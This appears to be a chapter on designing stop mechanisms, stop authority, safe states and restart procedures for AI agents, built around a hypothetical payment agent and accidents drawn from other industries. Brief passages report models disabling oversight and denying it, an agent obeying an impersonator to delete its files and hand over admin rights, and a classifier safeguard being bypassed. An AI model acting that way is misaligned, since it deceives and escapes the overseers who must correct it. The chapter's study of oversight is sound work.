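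Writing the rules in advance forces people to settle awkward cases, such as missing data. If the tracking signal disappears, the rocket may be out of control or may only have a broken sensor, and destroying a healthy rocket can itself endanger ships and aircraft. The FAA's method starts a countdown whose length depends on the rocket's state when the data vanished, and the system ends the flight if the countdown reaches zero. The payment firm could similarly hold all payments if the bank's confirmations stop for, say, ten minutes.

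Automatic rules can cover only failures that somebody has foreseen. Where a safety officer is still in charge of a rocket flight, the FAA supports a rule that allows an abort if the flight is "obviously erratic". The rule is a precaution against unforeseen failures, and the FAA does not let operators rely on it for failures they could have predicted. Ordinary organisations can foresee much less about an AI agent than engineers can about a rocket's path, so they should keep a manual off switch even if an automatic stop handles the fast failures.

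### How well people watch machines

A manual switch depends on someone paying attention, and experiments since the 1940s give reasons to doubt that anyone will be. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals on long watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer tick round a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Watching an agent that fails once in several months is far duller than watching Mackworth's dial.

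Another problem is that people stop checking reliable automation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that flagged events needing a response, while others had only the instruments. The aid did not flag a few events that the instruments displayed correctly. Students with the aid missed about two in five of these events, and students without it missed hardly any. An alert on the payment agent could likewise lead the supervisor to treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. It is worth having staff check a few payments at random even when no alert has sounded.

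People also vary widely in how fast they can take over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The typical driver needed about five or six seconds, but the slowest took nearly 26. A designer who allowed ten seconds because the typical driver needs six would leave some drivers without enough time.

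The exact figures will not carry over, because none of these people was supervising an AI agent, and students in a laboratory have less to lose than a payments supervisor. Still, the experiments are consistent with the unread emails at Knight and with the FAA's experience that officers respond more slowly after a normal flight. A review should assume that the supervisor will be doing something else when the fault begins, and require evidence from unannounced drills before it accepts a shorter detection time.

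### Three ways to divide the work

A person can be responsible for stopping the system if the slowest plausible response fits within the time available, with some to spare. Someone must be on duty whenever the system runs, with at least some information from outside the system. This arrangement suits slow or unusual faults, which a person may notice before anyone could have written a rule for them.

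If there is too little time for a person to act, the machine should stop itself and a person should decide whether it may start again. This requires a measurement that can distinguish a fault from normal work, and people must set the limit beforehand, when they have time to argue about it. The organisation must also be able to tolerate false alarms. Mistakenly halting the payment agent for an hour is a nuisance, but mistakenly destroying a rocket is very expensive and possibly dangerous.

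Requiring a person to approve each action beforehand is suitable when a single action could do more harm than the organisation can bear. The actions must also be few enough for a person to examine properly, and able to wait until that person is free.

The payment firm can use all three. A clerk approves each payment above $10,000, and a program halts the agent when repeat payments to the same supplier pass a set total. The 15-minute hold gives the supervisor time to deal with everything else.

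## Stopping safely and starting again

Even if the supervisor stops the payment agent in time, payments may be half sent, invoices unpaid and suppliers left waiting, and any of these can do harm. Reviewers therefore have to define the agent's safe state, a condition in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define one, so each organisation has to write its own definition. Older technologies are a good guide to what people forget to include.

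### What has to keep running

Operators follow a written sequence when they shut down a chemical plant because the running process keeps the plant's heat and pressure in check. If the reaction gives off heat, they typically cut the feed first and leave the cooling and the stirrer on until the reaction dies down. Stopping the stirrer first could make the restart dangerous, because unreacted material could build up and then react all at once when somebody switched the stirrer back on.

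A stopped machine may also depend on another machine that is still running. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrics, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, just over seven miles away, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez recounts that Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure a stopped train.

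Reviewers should ask the same questions about software: what has to stay on after the stop, for how long, and who might switch it off without knowing. For an agent, the logs usually need to stay on. Perez warns that cutting the power to a server may destroy the records needed to reconstruct what happened.

Some systems must keep running until they reach a safe state. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An agent copying records between two databases may also do less harm if it finishes the current record before stopping, as long as that step is short and the reviewers allowed for it in advance.

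### A halted train on a busy line

London Underground trains have an alarm that stops the train only if part of it is at a platform. Anywhere else, the train carries on to the next station, because staff can best deal with an emergency there. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes an incident in which the alarm worked as designed but passengers still ended up in danger.

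At about 18:35 on Sunday 25 August 2013, smoke from an electrical fault entered a busy Central line train as it left Holland Park. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres, with the front carriage partly in the tunnel and the rest of the train at the platform. The doors stayed locked. Passengers pulled six more alarms in under three minutes, saw no staff and noticed little or no response from the driver. About 13 of them, including children, climbed over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. The driver opened the doors about four minutes after the train stopped. The fire brigade found no fire, and nobody reported an injury.

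The stop also halted westbound trains for 19 minutes and left another train stalled in the tunnel behind, where the alarm's designers least want passengers to be during an emergency.

The driver had 20 years' experience and had passed all his assessments, but every alarm he had dealt with since 2009 had involved a single handle. London Underground used the incident to train staff for some years and then dropped it from the syllabus, according to the chief inspector's comments in Railway Gazette. In May 2023 passengers climbed out of a smoky, partly platformed train at Clapham Common after its doors stayed shut. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) lists the failure to retain the earlier lessons as a possible underlying factor.

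In both cases the train had stopped, but keeping passengers safe also required opening the doors and telling them what to do. A plan for stopping any system should cover the first few minutes after the halt, including who informs the people affected and what they will do if they hear nothing.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its "minimal risk condition". SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane, pulling over or returning to a depot, and the safest option depends on what is around it.

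Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in traffic, but not always. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

The opposite problem arose on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that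 a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had managed early on and the trouble came in the evening.

The cars blocked the road while they waited for answers. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. One supervisor pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since many two-minute stops in heavy traffic would not have held up an emergency vehicle. But in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold trying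 to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one confused car, but it works badly when hundreds are confused for the same reason and share one group of helpers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo and the city agreed the company had also relied too much on emergency crews to remove its cars. In a blackout those crews have more urgent work. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars could have received no remote assistance if all wireless communication had failed, as it might in a worse power cut.

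Waymo said a little after seven that evening that it had suspended the service, and it was running again by Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It has since begun giving cars information about outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for remote help, but it relies more on the cars' own decisions, and a reviewer would want evidence that those decisions are good enough.

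The same thing could happen in an office. If fifty agents pause and ask for approval whenever a shared database fails, the supervisor will receive fifty requests at once. The safe state has to work for the largest number of systems likely to stop together.

### When a stop gets more dangerous every year

Stratospheric aerosol injection is an extreme example of a system that becomes harder to stop the longer it runs. The proposal is to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 20 kilometres up. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere far longer and would keep accumulating if emissions continued. The particles would offset the resulting warming without removing its cause, so if the flights ended suddenly, much of that warming would arrive within a decade or two.

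In 2007 the climate scientists Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira modelled a sudden end to this kind of cooling after it had offset the warming from continued high emissions. In their model, temperatures rose up to 20 times as fast as they were rising in 2007, or as much as 4°C in a decade. Christopher Trisos and colleagues examined a milder case in 2018, with emissions partly controlled and five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide injected each year for fifty years. After a sudden stop, a species in a typical place would have to move more than 10 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature.

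These figures assume that the injections stop completely and nobody resumes them. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this is less likely than people suppose. Particles already in the stratosphere would give operators some months to resume, and spare equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the programme against all but the most extreme catastrophes. Operators could also phase out the injections safely over decades, and deep cuts in emissions would leave less warming to offset. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on simple scenarios and depends on governments paying for spare equipment for generations.

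A small outdoor test of solar geoengineering, such as Britain's abandoned SPICE experiment, could end at any time without causing sudden warming. After fifty years of full-scale use, operators could still ground the aircraft, but doing so would cause that warming. Before large-scale use begins, a review body has to decide how such a system could end, because the off switch may later be too dangerous to use.

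### Dependence and the fallback

Organisations come to depend on a technology in more ordinary ways. Suppose the payment agent works well for two years. The finance department doesn't replace two clerks who leave, cancels the licence for its old payment software and promises suppliers faster payment. Each decision saves money or pleases somebody, and none of them changes the off switch. But stopping the agent would now leave the firm without the staff and software it needs to pay suppliers on time, and the supervisor, who knows this, will hesitate to use the switch.

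Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself remove human control over a society if people keep the power to decide, can still replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. A firm can check whether it still meets these conditions by examining its fallback, which is how work continues while the system is off.

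The fallback need not match normal service. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum during an AI-related interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. The payment firm's minimum is to pay the invoices that cannot wait, which are about 480 a day, or 5% of the total. The firm normally pays the rest five working days before they are due.

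| Test | What reviewers ask | The payment firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How much of the work can people or older tools do? | Four clerks, at three minutes a payment, can make 560 payments in a seven-hour day. The agent makes 9,600 in eight hours. |
| Staff | Who will do it, and when did they last do it? | Four named clerks, who each pay invoices by hand one morning a month |
| Data | Can they see what they need while the system is off? | Yes, from an hourly copy of unpaid invoices and verified accounts that the agent cannot alter |
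| Duration | When does the fallback fail? | After five working days, when the ordinary invoices start to fall due as well |

Working manually one morning a month takes little time and maintains a skill that London Underground's experience suggests would otherwise fade. Reviewers should repeat the four tests whenever the department loses staff or retires a tool.

A supplier can also force a stop, without warning and for longer than the firm has planned. Claude Fable 5, one of two models that Anthropic withdrew on 12 June 2026, did not return worldwide until 1 July. A payment agent built on that model would have been off for nearly three weeks, and the clerks would have fallen behind after one week. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security vendors who advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model, plan a fallback for the important ones and avoid relying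 on one provider. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, one of those vendors, says smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

The advice is sound, but a second provider is only useful if it passes some tests of its own. Reviewers can imagine the model disappearing at noon tomorrow and ask:

- Has the review body approved the replacement model with these permissions? A different model may make different mistakes.
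- Could the same event remove both models, for instance because they run in the same cloud or fall under the same government order?
- Can the firm still read its own records if the provider closes its account?
- What can pay the ordinary invoices if no model is available?

For this firm, the last answer should be the old payment software, which pays matched invoices in bulk without an AI model. Keeping the software's licence would let the firm use this fallback for months instead of days.

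### The payment agent stopped in mid-batch

Suppose the ledger fault begins at 10:00 and the agent starts paying old invoices again. The supervisor completes the stop at 10:08. Because of the 15-minute hold, 300 payments are waiting, of which the agent made 140 before the fault and 160 after it. The payment software sends approved payments to the bank in batches of 20, and the stop has interrupted one batch halfway through. The firm now has five groups of payments to sort out:

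| State at 10:08 | Payments | Value | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, and the bank has confirmed them | 12 | $24,000 | Mark the invoices as paid |
| Sent, but no confirmation has arrived | 5 | $10,000 | Ask the bank about each one, and resend nothing until it answers |
| In the same batch, not yet sent | 3 | $6,000 | Check them and pay by the due date |
| On hold, made before 10:00 | 140 | $280,000 | Check them and pay by the due date |
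| On hold, made after 10:00 | 160 | $320,000 | Cancel the duplicates |

The stop broke the connection after the firm sent the five unconfirmed payment instructions but before the bank replied, so the firm cannot tell from its own records whether the bank has them. If staff send them again, some suppliers may be paid twice, but if staff assume they went through, some may never be paid. Each payment therefore needs a unique reference number so that the bank can look it up and, if it offers the service, reject a duplicate.

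At 10:08 nobody knows when the fault began, so staff have to treat all 300 held payments as suspect. They should check them against the bank's list of completed payments, not the ledger, because the ledger caused the problem. The stop should cancel the payment instructions but keep a list of them so that staff can check them.

Meanwhile two of the clerks start on the urgent invoices, beginning with those from suppliers who would halt deliveries if they weren't paid. They check each invoice against the bank's list. A fraudster may well try a forged invoice while the office is busy, so another employee approves anything above $10,000, the same limit as for the agent. The clerks use their own bank logins, which still work after the supervisor revokes the agent's credential. But if the supervisor has to use the backup switch, the bank will refuse the clerks' electronic instructions too. The firm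 should agree in advance how to make a few payments in that case, perhaps at a branch.

A stop for another reason may call for different treatment of the queue. If the model provider had withdrawn its service at 10:00, there would be nothing wrong with the payments on hold, and cancelling them would only add to the clerks' work. The supervisor's written instructions should cover both cases and include a rule to hold everything when the reason is unclear.

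### Starting again

A restart can be more dangerous than the stop. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people while operators were starting up a unit after maintenance. When the organisation approves the off switch, it should also write down the restart condition, meaning what somebody must show before the system may run again. If it waits until after a stop, the department will be under pressure to accept any condition that gets work moving again.

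The grounding of the 737 MAX is a useful model. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review and recertify the design. The ban ended in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. Perez observes that the return required only proof that the risk had been removed, not a completed accident investigation.

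For the payment agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone attempts a repair, an engineer copies the logs, the agent's instructions and settings, the ledger and the bank's records to a place where neither the agent nor its operators can change them.
2. **Find the cause.** Engineers reproduce the fault on a copy of the system that cannot reach the bank. They then correct the ledger and make the payment software refuse a second payment for the same invoice unless a person approves it.
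3. **Repair the effects.** Staff look for earlier cases of the same fault. If they found six duplicates from the previous week, worth $12,000, they would ask those suppliers for refunds or deduct the money from the next invoices.
4. **Run at reduced scope.** For one day the agent makes two payments a minute, none above $2,000. If the fault returned and the hold failed as well, the agent could send at most $32,000 in the eight minutes a stop takes. Anthropic likewise restored Fable 5 in stages.
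5. **Get independent approval.** Two members of the review body, one of them the outsider, approve the reduced run and later the return to full speed. The supervisor and the finance department can supply evidence but cannot approve either step.

In the third step, the fallback can lead to duplicate payments. In two days the clerks would pay 960 urgent invoices by hand, worth $1.92 million. If they had not recorded these payments in the ledger, the agent would treat the invoices as unpaid when it restarted and pay them all again. Someone has to match the clerks' payments with the ledger before the agent's access is restored.

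The schedule has to fit within the five days the fallback lasts. Repairs take two days and running at reduced scope takes one, which leaves two days to spare. A firm with a shorter fallback would be tempted to skip the reduced run.

Sometimes engineers cannot find the cause, which is quite likely if the fault lies in a language model's choices rather than in a ledger. Keeping the agent off until they can explain the fault might mean keeping it off permanently. The reviewers could instead allow it back with permissions so narrow that the firm could bear the loss if the same thing happened again. The firm should treat this as a new arrangement and not restore the old permissions merely because several weeks have passed without a repeat.

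A slow restart can also discourage people from stopping the system. If every false alarm kept the agent offline for three days, the supervisor would soon start waiting until they were certain something was wrong before stopping it. False alarms therefore need a faster restart process. If the bank's records and the queue show no wrong payments, and staff can explain what set off the alarm, one reviewer on call can approve the agent's return within the hour. The reviewer must still come from outside the finance department, and the evidence still goes into the record.

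## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

The escalator that fatally trapped a man at Davis station in February 2026 had a working off switch that anyone could use, but for more than twenty minutes no passing rider pressed it. Some tried to help. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) describes video of one man checking on him and walking away, and of a group pulling at his legs.

Nobody has established why these riders did not press the red button, but indifference alone cannot explain it. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders may not have connected the trapped man with the button. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July incident on the same escalator, the person just ahead of the trapped rider did press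 it. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator.

A reviewer with a checklist would have approved this escalator because it had a working switch. The review also has to decide who holds stop authority, the recognised power to order a halt without first persuading anyone else, and what evidence they need before using it.

### Four ways to assign stop authority

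An organisation can give the power to anyone present, to a trained operator, to a senior officer or to two people acting jointly. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely:

| Who may stop the system | Where it fits | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | The hazard is visible and stopping is safe | Needless stops, or no stop because everyone leaves it to someone else |
| A trained operator | Stopping takes skill, or has to follow a sequence | The operator explains the warning away |
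| A senior officer | The fault is slow and stopping is very expensive | The stop comes too late |
| Two people jointly | A wrongful stop could itself be disastrous | No stop, because one of them is absent or unconvinced |

An organisation that fears needless stops may hide the switch. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons in case pranksters used them and made riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Misuse is a real problem, though. In 2018 the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. Railways leave the alarm within everyone's reach and fine people who use it "without reasonable cause".

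Software that people can stop from a distance needs more caution, because "anyone present" could mean anyone on the internet. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. The system that carries out a stop therefore has to check who is asking, and the agent should have no part in that check.

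Trained operators know more than bystanders, but their experience can mislead them. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed to be mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Even with training and a clear rule, an operator who reads the signs correctly may still fail to order a stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A pilot close to the runway has usually landed safely from similar approaches before, and a supervisor whose agent has always recovered from odd behaviour may likewise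 expect it to recover again.

Senior officers can judge how a stop would affect the whole organisation, but they are rarely watching the system and may be held responsible for those effects. Without the 15-minute hold on payments, a five-minute wait for the finance director's permission would let the payment agent send another $200,000. A senior officer's approval makes sense for closing a product line over several weeks, but in an emergency the officer should hear about the stop afterwards.

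Requiring two people to agree before a stop makes a missed stop more likely. Nuclear missile launches require two officers to act together because this makes a dangerous action harder to take, but the same rule on an off switch makes the safe action harder. Suppose each of two supervisors is available and convinced in 90% of emergencies, independently of the other. If both must agree, the stop happens in 81% of emergencies. If either can order it, the stop happens in 99%. Real supervisors share an office and a workload, so the gap would be smaller, but requiring both would still lead to more missed stops.

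Rocket launches use the opposite arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the launch team asks every station in turn before liftoff, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Requiring several people to agree to a stop is worth considering only where the stop could kill people, such as cutting the power to a hospital, and even there one person should be able to order a narrower halt.

Organisations can also split responsibility for a stop between those who see the danger and those who know how to stop safely. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The weakness is that the operator can still explain the warning away.

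### The andon cord and the cost of a false alarm

In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord beside the assembly line or, in some plants, presses a button. A signal board called an andon lights up to show where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. If they can fix it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that part of the line stops.

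The worker doesn't have to prove anything. The line stops unless the leader clears the problem, so a busy or undecided leader cannot block the stop by doing nothing.

The payment firm can copy this. Any clerk may freeze the queue of outgoing payments, which delays the payments without cancelling them. The freeze alerts the supervisor on duty, who has 15 minutes to examine the bank's records and either release the queue or revoke the agent's access. If the supervisor does neither, the firm's access system revokes the agent's access automatically. The supervisor can also order a full stop at any time.

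Clerks will not use this power if it gets them into trouble, so they need the same protection from punishment as Toyota's workers. A written promise of protection is easy to undermine. If the finance department's bonus depends on paying invoices on time, every false alarm costs the clerk's colleagues money, so the firm should leave time lost to stops out of such targets. After a false alarm, it should also ask why the alarm looked convincing before it asks who raised it, since a confusing screen will mislead the next clerk too.

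Protection for people who order a stop need not cover deliberate misuse. The railways' test of "reasonable cause" works well because a clerk who saw something odd had reasonable cause even if the explanation was innocent. The rule should also protect a supervisor who decided, on the evidence available, to let the agent run. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without really controlling it. A supervisor who has the switch but lacks the time or information to use it is in that position.

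### What counts as enough evidence

A trigger is evidence, agreed in advance, that justifies or requires a stop. It can be a measured limit, a reported event or a person's judgement, and most systems need all three because each misses something different.

Measured limits leave the least room for argument, but they catch only what somebody chose to measure. An agent can drift away from its task through a series of small steps that are each sensible on their own. In an experiment Perez cites, a monitor that examined the sequence of an agent's steps detected about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. The payment agent's limit on repeat payments similarly catches a pattern that a limit on each payment would miss.

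Reported events cover what the instruments do not show. A supplier who calls to say the firm has paid twice may know about the fault before the supervisor does. The firm should decide in advance that an outsider's word is enough to freeze the queue, since the supervisor can check the claim within minutes. Someone must also be responsible for following up each report. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

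A firm can treat an unanswered report as grounds for a stop, as Victorian railways did with unanswered warnings. Before radio, staff warned drivers with detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded under a train's wheels. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required gatekeepers as well as drivers and guards to carry them. A driver who heard one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

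Stopping a system on judgement allows staff to respond to faults that nobody foresaw. Judgement is also the easiest trigger to dispute, because a supervisor who feels that something is wrong may face a department with figures showing that everything is normal. The organisation should state plainly that the person on duty may stop the system on judgement alone and explain the reason in the decision record afterwards.

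Evidence about one system does not always justify stopping others. In March 2019 regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. All the aircraft shared a design, so a fault in two of them was a good reason to suspect the rest. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, though the department soon issued another order with the same effect. An organisation that finds a fault in one agent should stop every copy with the same model, instructions and permissions, but it needs further evidence before it stops unrelated agents.

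### When a stop is worth its cost

The person on duty rarely knows for certain that there is a fault. Stopping costs about the same whether or not the fault is real, but it prevents harm only if the fault is real. A stop is therefore worth ordering when

probability of a fault × harm avoided > cost of stopping,

which is the same as

probability of a fault > cost of stopping ÷ harm avoided.

Suppose stopping the agent would cost the payment firm $10,000, mostly in staff time and late payments, and would prevent a $200,000 loss if something were seriously wrong. The supervisor should stop the agent if the chance of a serious problem is above $10,000 ÷ $200,000, or 5%.

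If the supervisor always stopped at exactly that threshold, 19 stops in 20 would turn out to be unnecessary, but all 20 would have been the right decision given the evidence at the time. An organisation that punishes false alarms in effect tells staff to wait for much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

The calculation counts only the harm that the stop can still prevent. If $150,000 could no longer be recovered and $50,000 remained at risk, the threshold would rise to 20%. A cheaper stop lowers the threshold. If freezing the queue for a few minutes costs $500 and the full $200,000 is still at risk, the threshold is 0.25%, so the firm can let clerks freeze the queue on a much weaker suspicion than the supervisor needs for a full stop.

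The rule is less helpful when nobody knows the probability that the agent is faulty. Suppose an alert sounds in 90% of the hours when the agent is faulty and in 2% of the hours when it is working normally. If the agent is faulty in 50 of every 10,000 hours, the alert will sound in 45 of those and in 199 normal hours. The chance that an alert is real is 45 in 244, or 18%, and the supervisor should stop the agent. If the agent is faulty in only 10 of every 10,000 hours, the chance falls to about 4%, just below the threshold. The right decision therefore depends on how often the agent is faulty, which a firm with a new agent cannot know.

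An agent may also distort the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied doing so. An estimate based on an agent's own logs could therefore be too low just when the danger is greatest. If the bank's records don't allow a reliable estimate of the probability either, the supervisor should rely on triggers that the review body fixed in advance.

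When a delay could allow permanent harm, it is usually best to stop first and investigate during the halt, because better evidence may come too late to help. This holds only if the stop itself can be reversed. If any loss could be recovered, waiting a few minutes for better evidence may be sensible.

Permanent harm is also hard to price. The formula does not account for the fact that a loss that bankrupts the firm is worse than ten losses a tenth of the size, and reasonable people will not agree on a dollar value for a death. Very large figures make the rule almost useless. If someone claims that a fault could cost $1 billion, a $10,000 stop is justified at a probability of 0.001%, and nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence. For such harms, the review body should list the events that require a stop, such as an agent gaining access it was never given, so that the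 person on duty does not have to estimate anything.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute between the United States government and Anthropic began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic made its most capable kind of model available to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Programs called classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. The public release depended heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who got around them would have abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict.

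On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to an article by lawyers on Mondaq, this cut off British users without warning, and Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for such a suspension. Customers bore some of the losses from a decision in which they had no say.

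The government's evidence was a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. According to Mondaq, the government was concerned that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. On this view, the safeguards that had made a public release acceptable had failed, and waiting for an attack would have defeated the purpose of a stop. Officials can also have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, since attackers could use the details of a bypass. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was.

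Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The two sides were in effect using different estimates in the threshold rule. Serious misuse was less likely if the bypass was narrow, and withdrawing these two models would prevent less harm if attackers could turn to others. The government could answer that a fault in a model with hundreds of millions of potential users justifies a stop even at a low probability. Anthropic's weakest argument was that no harm had occurred so far, because the threshold concerns future harm. The government's case was weakest in asking others to accept its estimate without seeing the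 basis for it.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, the government validated the fix, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The repair suggests that the bypass was real and that Anthropic could fix it fairly quickly, but it does not show whether the danger justified withdrawing the models from everyone.

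The dispute over authority also remained unresolved. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so Perez had to take the directive's terms from Anthropic's statement and press reports. Much of what is known about the government's position comes from Anthropic, its opponent in the dispute. That same month, OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, based on a voluntary agreement. Bills now before legislators would give governments clearer powers.

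The same argument can arise within an organisation, for instance when its security team wants to withdraw a product that the sales department has just launched. The organisation should decide in advance that a stop stays in force while the two sides argue, and that whoever ordered it must show the evidence to the review body within a day or two. A narrower stop, such as suspending payments to one group of suppliers, would also give the two sides less to argue about.

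### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of AI incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm. He used 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. He excluded 187 of these because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

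Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents. Companies halted their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

Perez judged that no stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody had an available stop and did not use it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. He sorted the missing element into legal or institutional authority on one side and technology on the other:

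| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Sometimes no one has the authority to order a stop. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution existed to review or withdraw it. In other cases, the technology needed to stop does not exist. When a Tesla drove under a white trailer in 2016, no existing system could have recognised the danger and braked.

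"Missing authority" often means that nobody could make the operator stop its own system, even though the operator had the means. The two models did not reliably distinguish this from an available stop that went unused, and their answers differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents. The distinction matters less to the operator, which could have stopped the system in either case. Naming someone with the authority to stop it would address both problems.

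The models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents and on what had stopped the system in 80%, but they agreed in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a stricter measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, though this measure tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases where the models had agreed and changed five, so agreement between two models does not guarantee that they are right.

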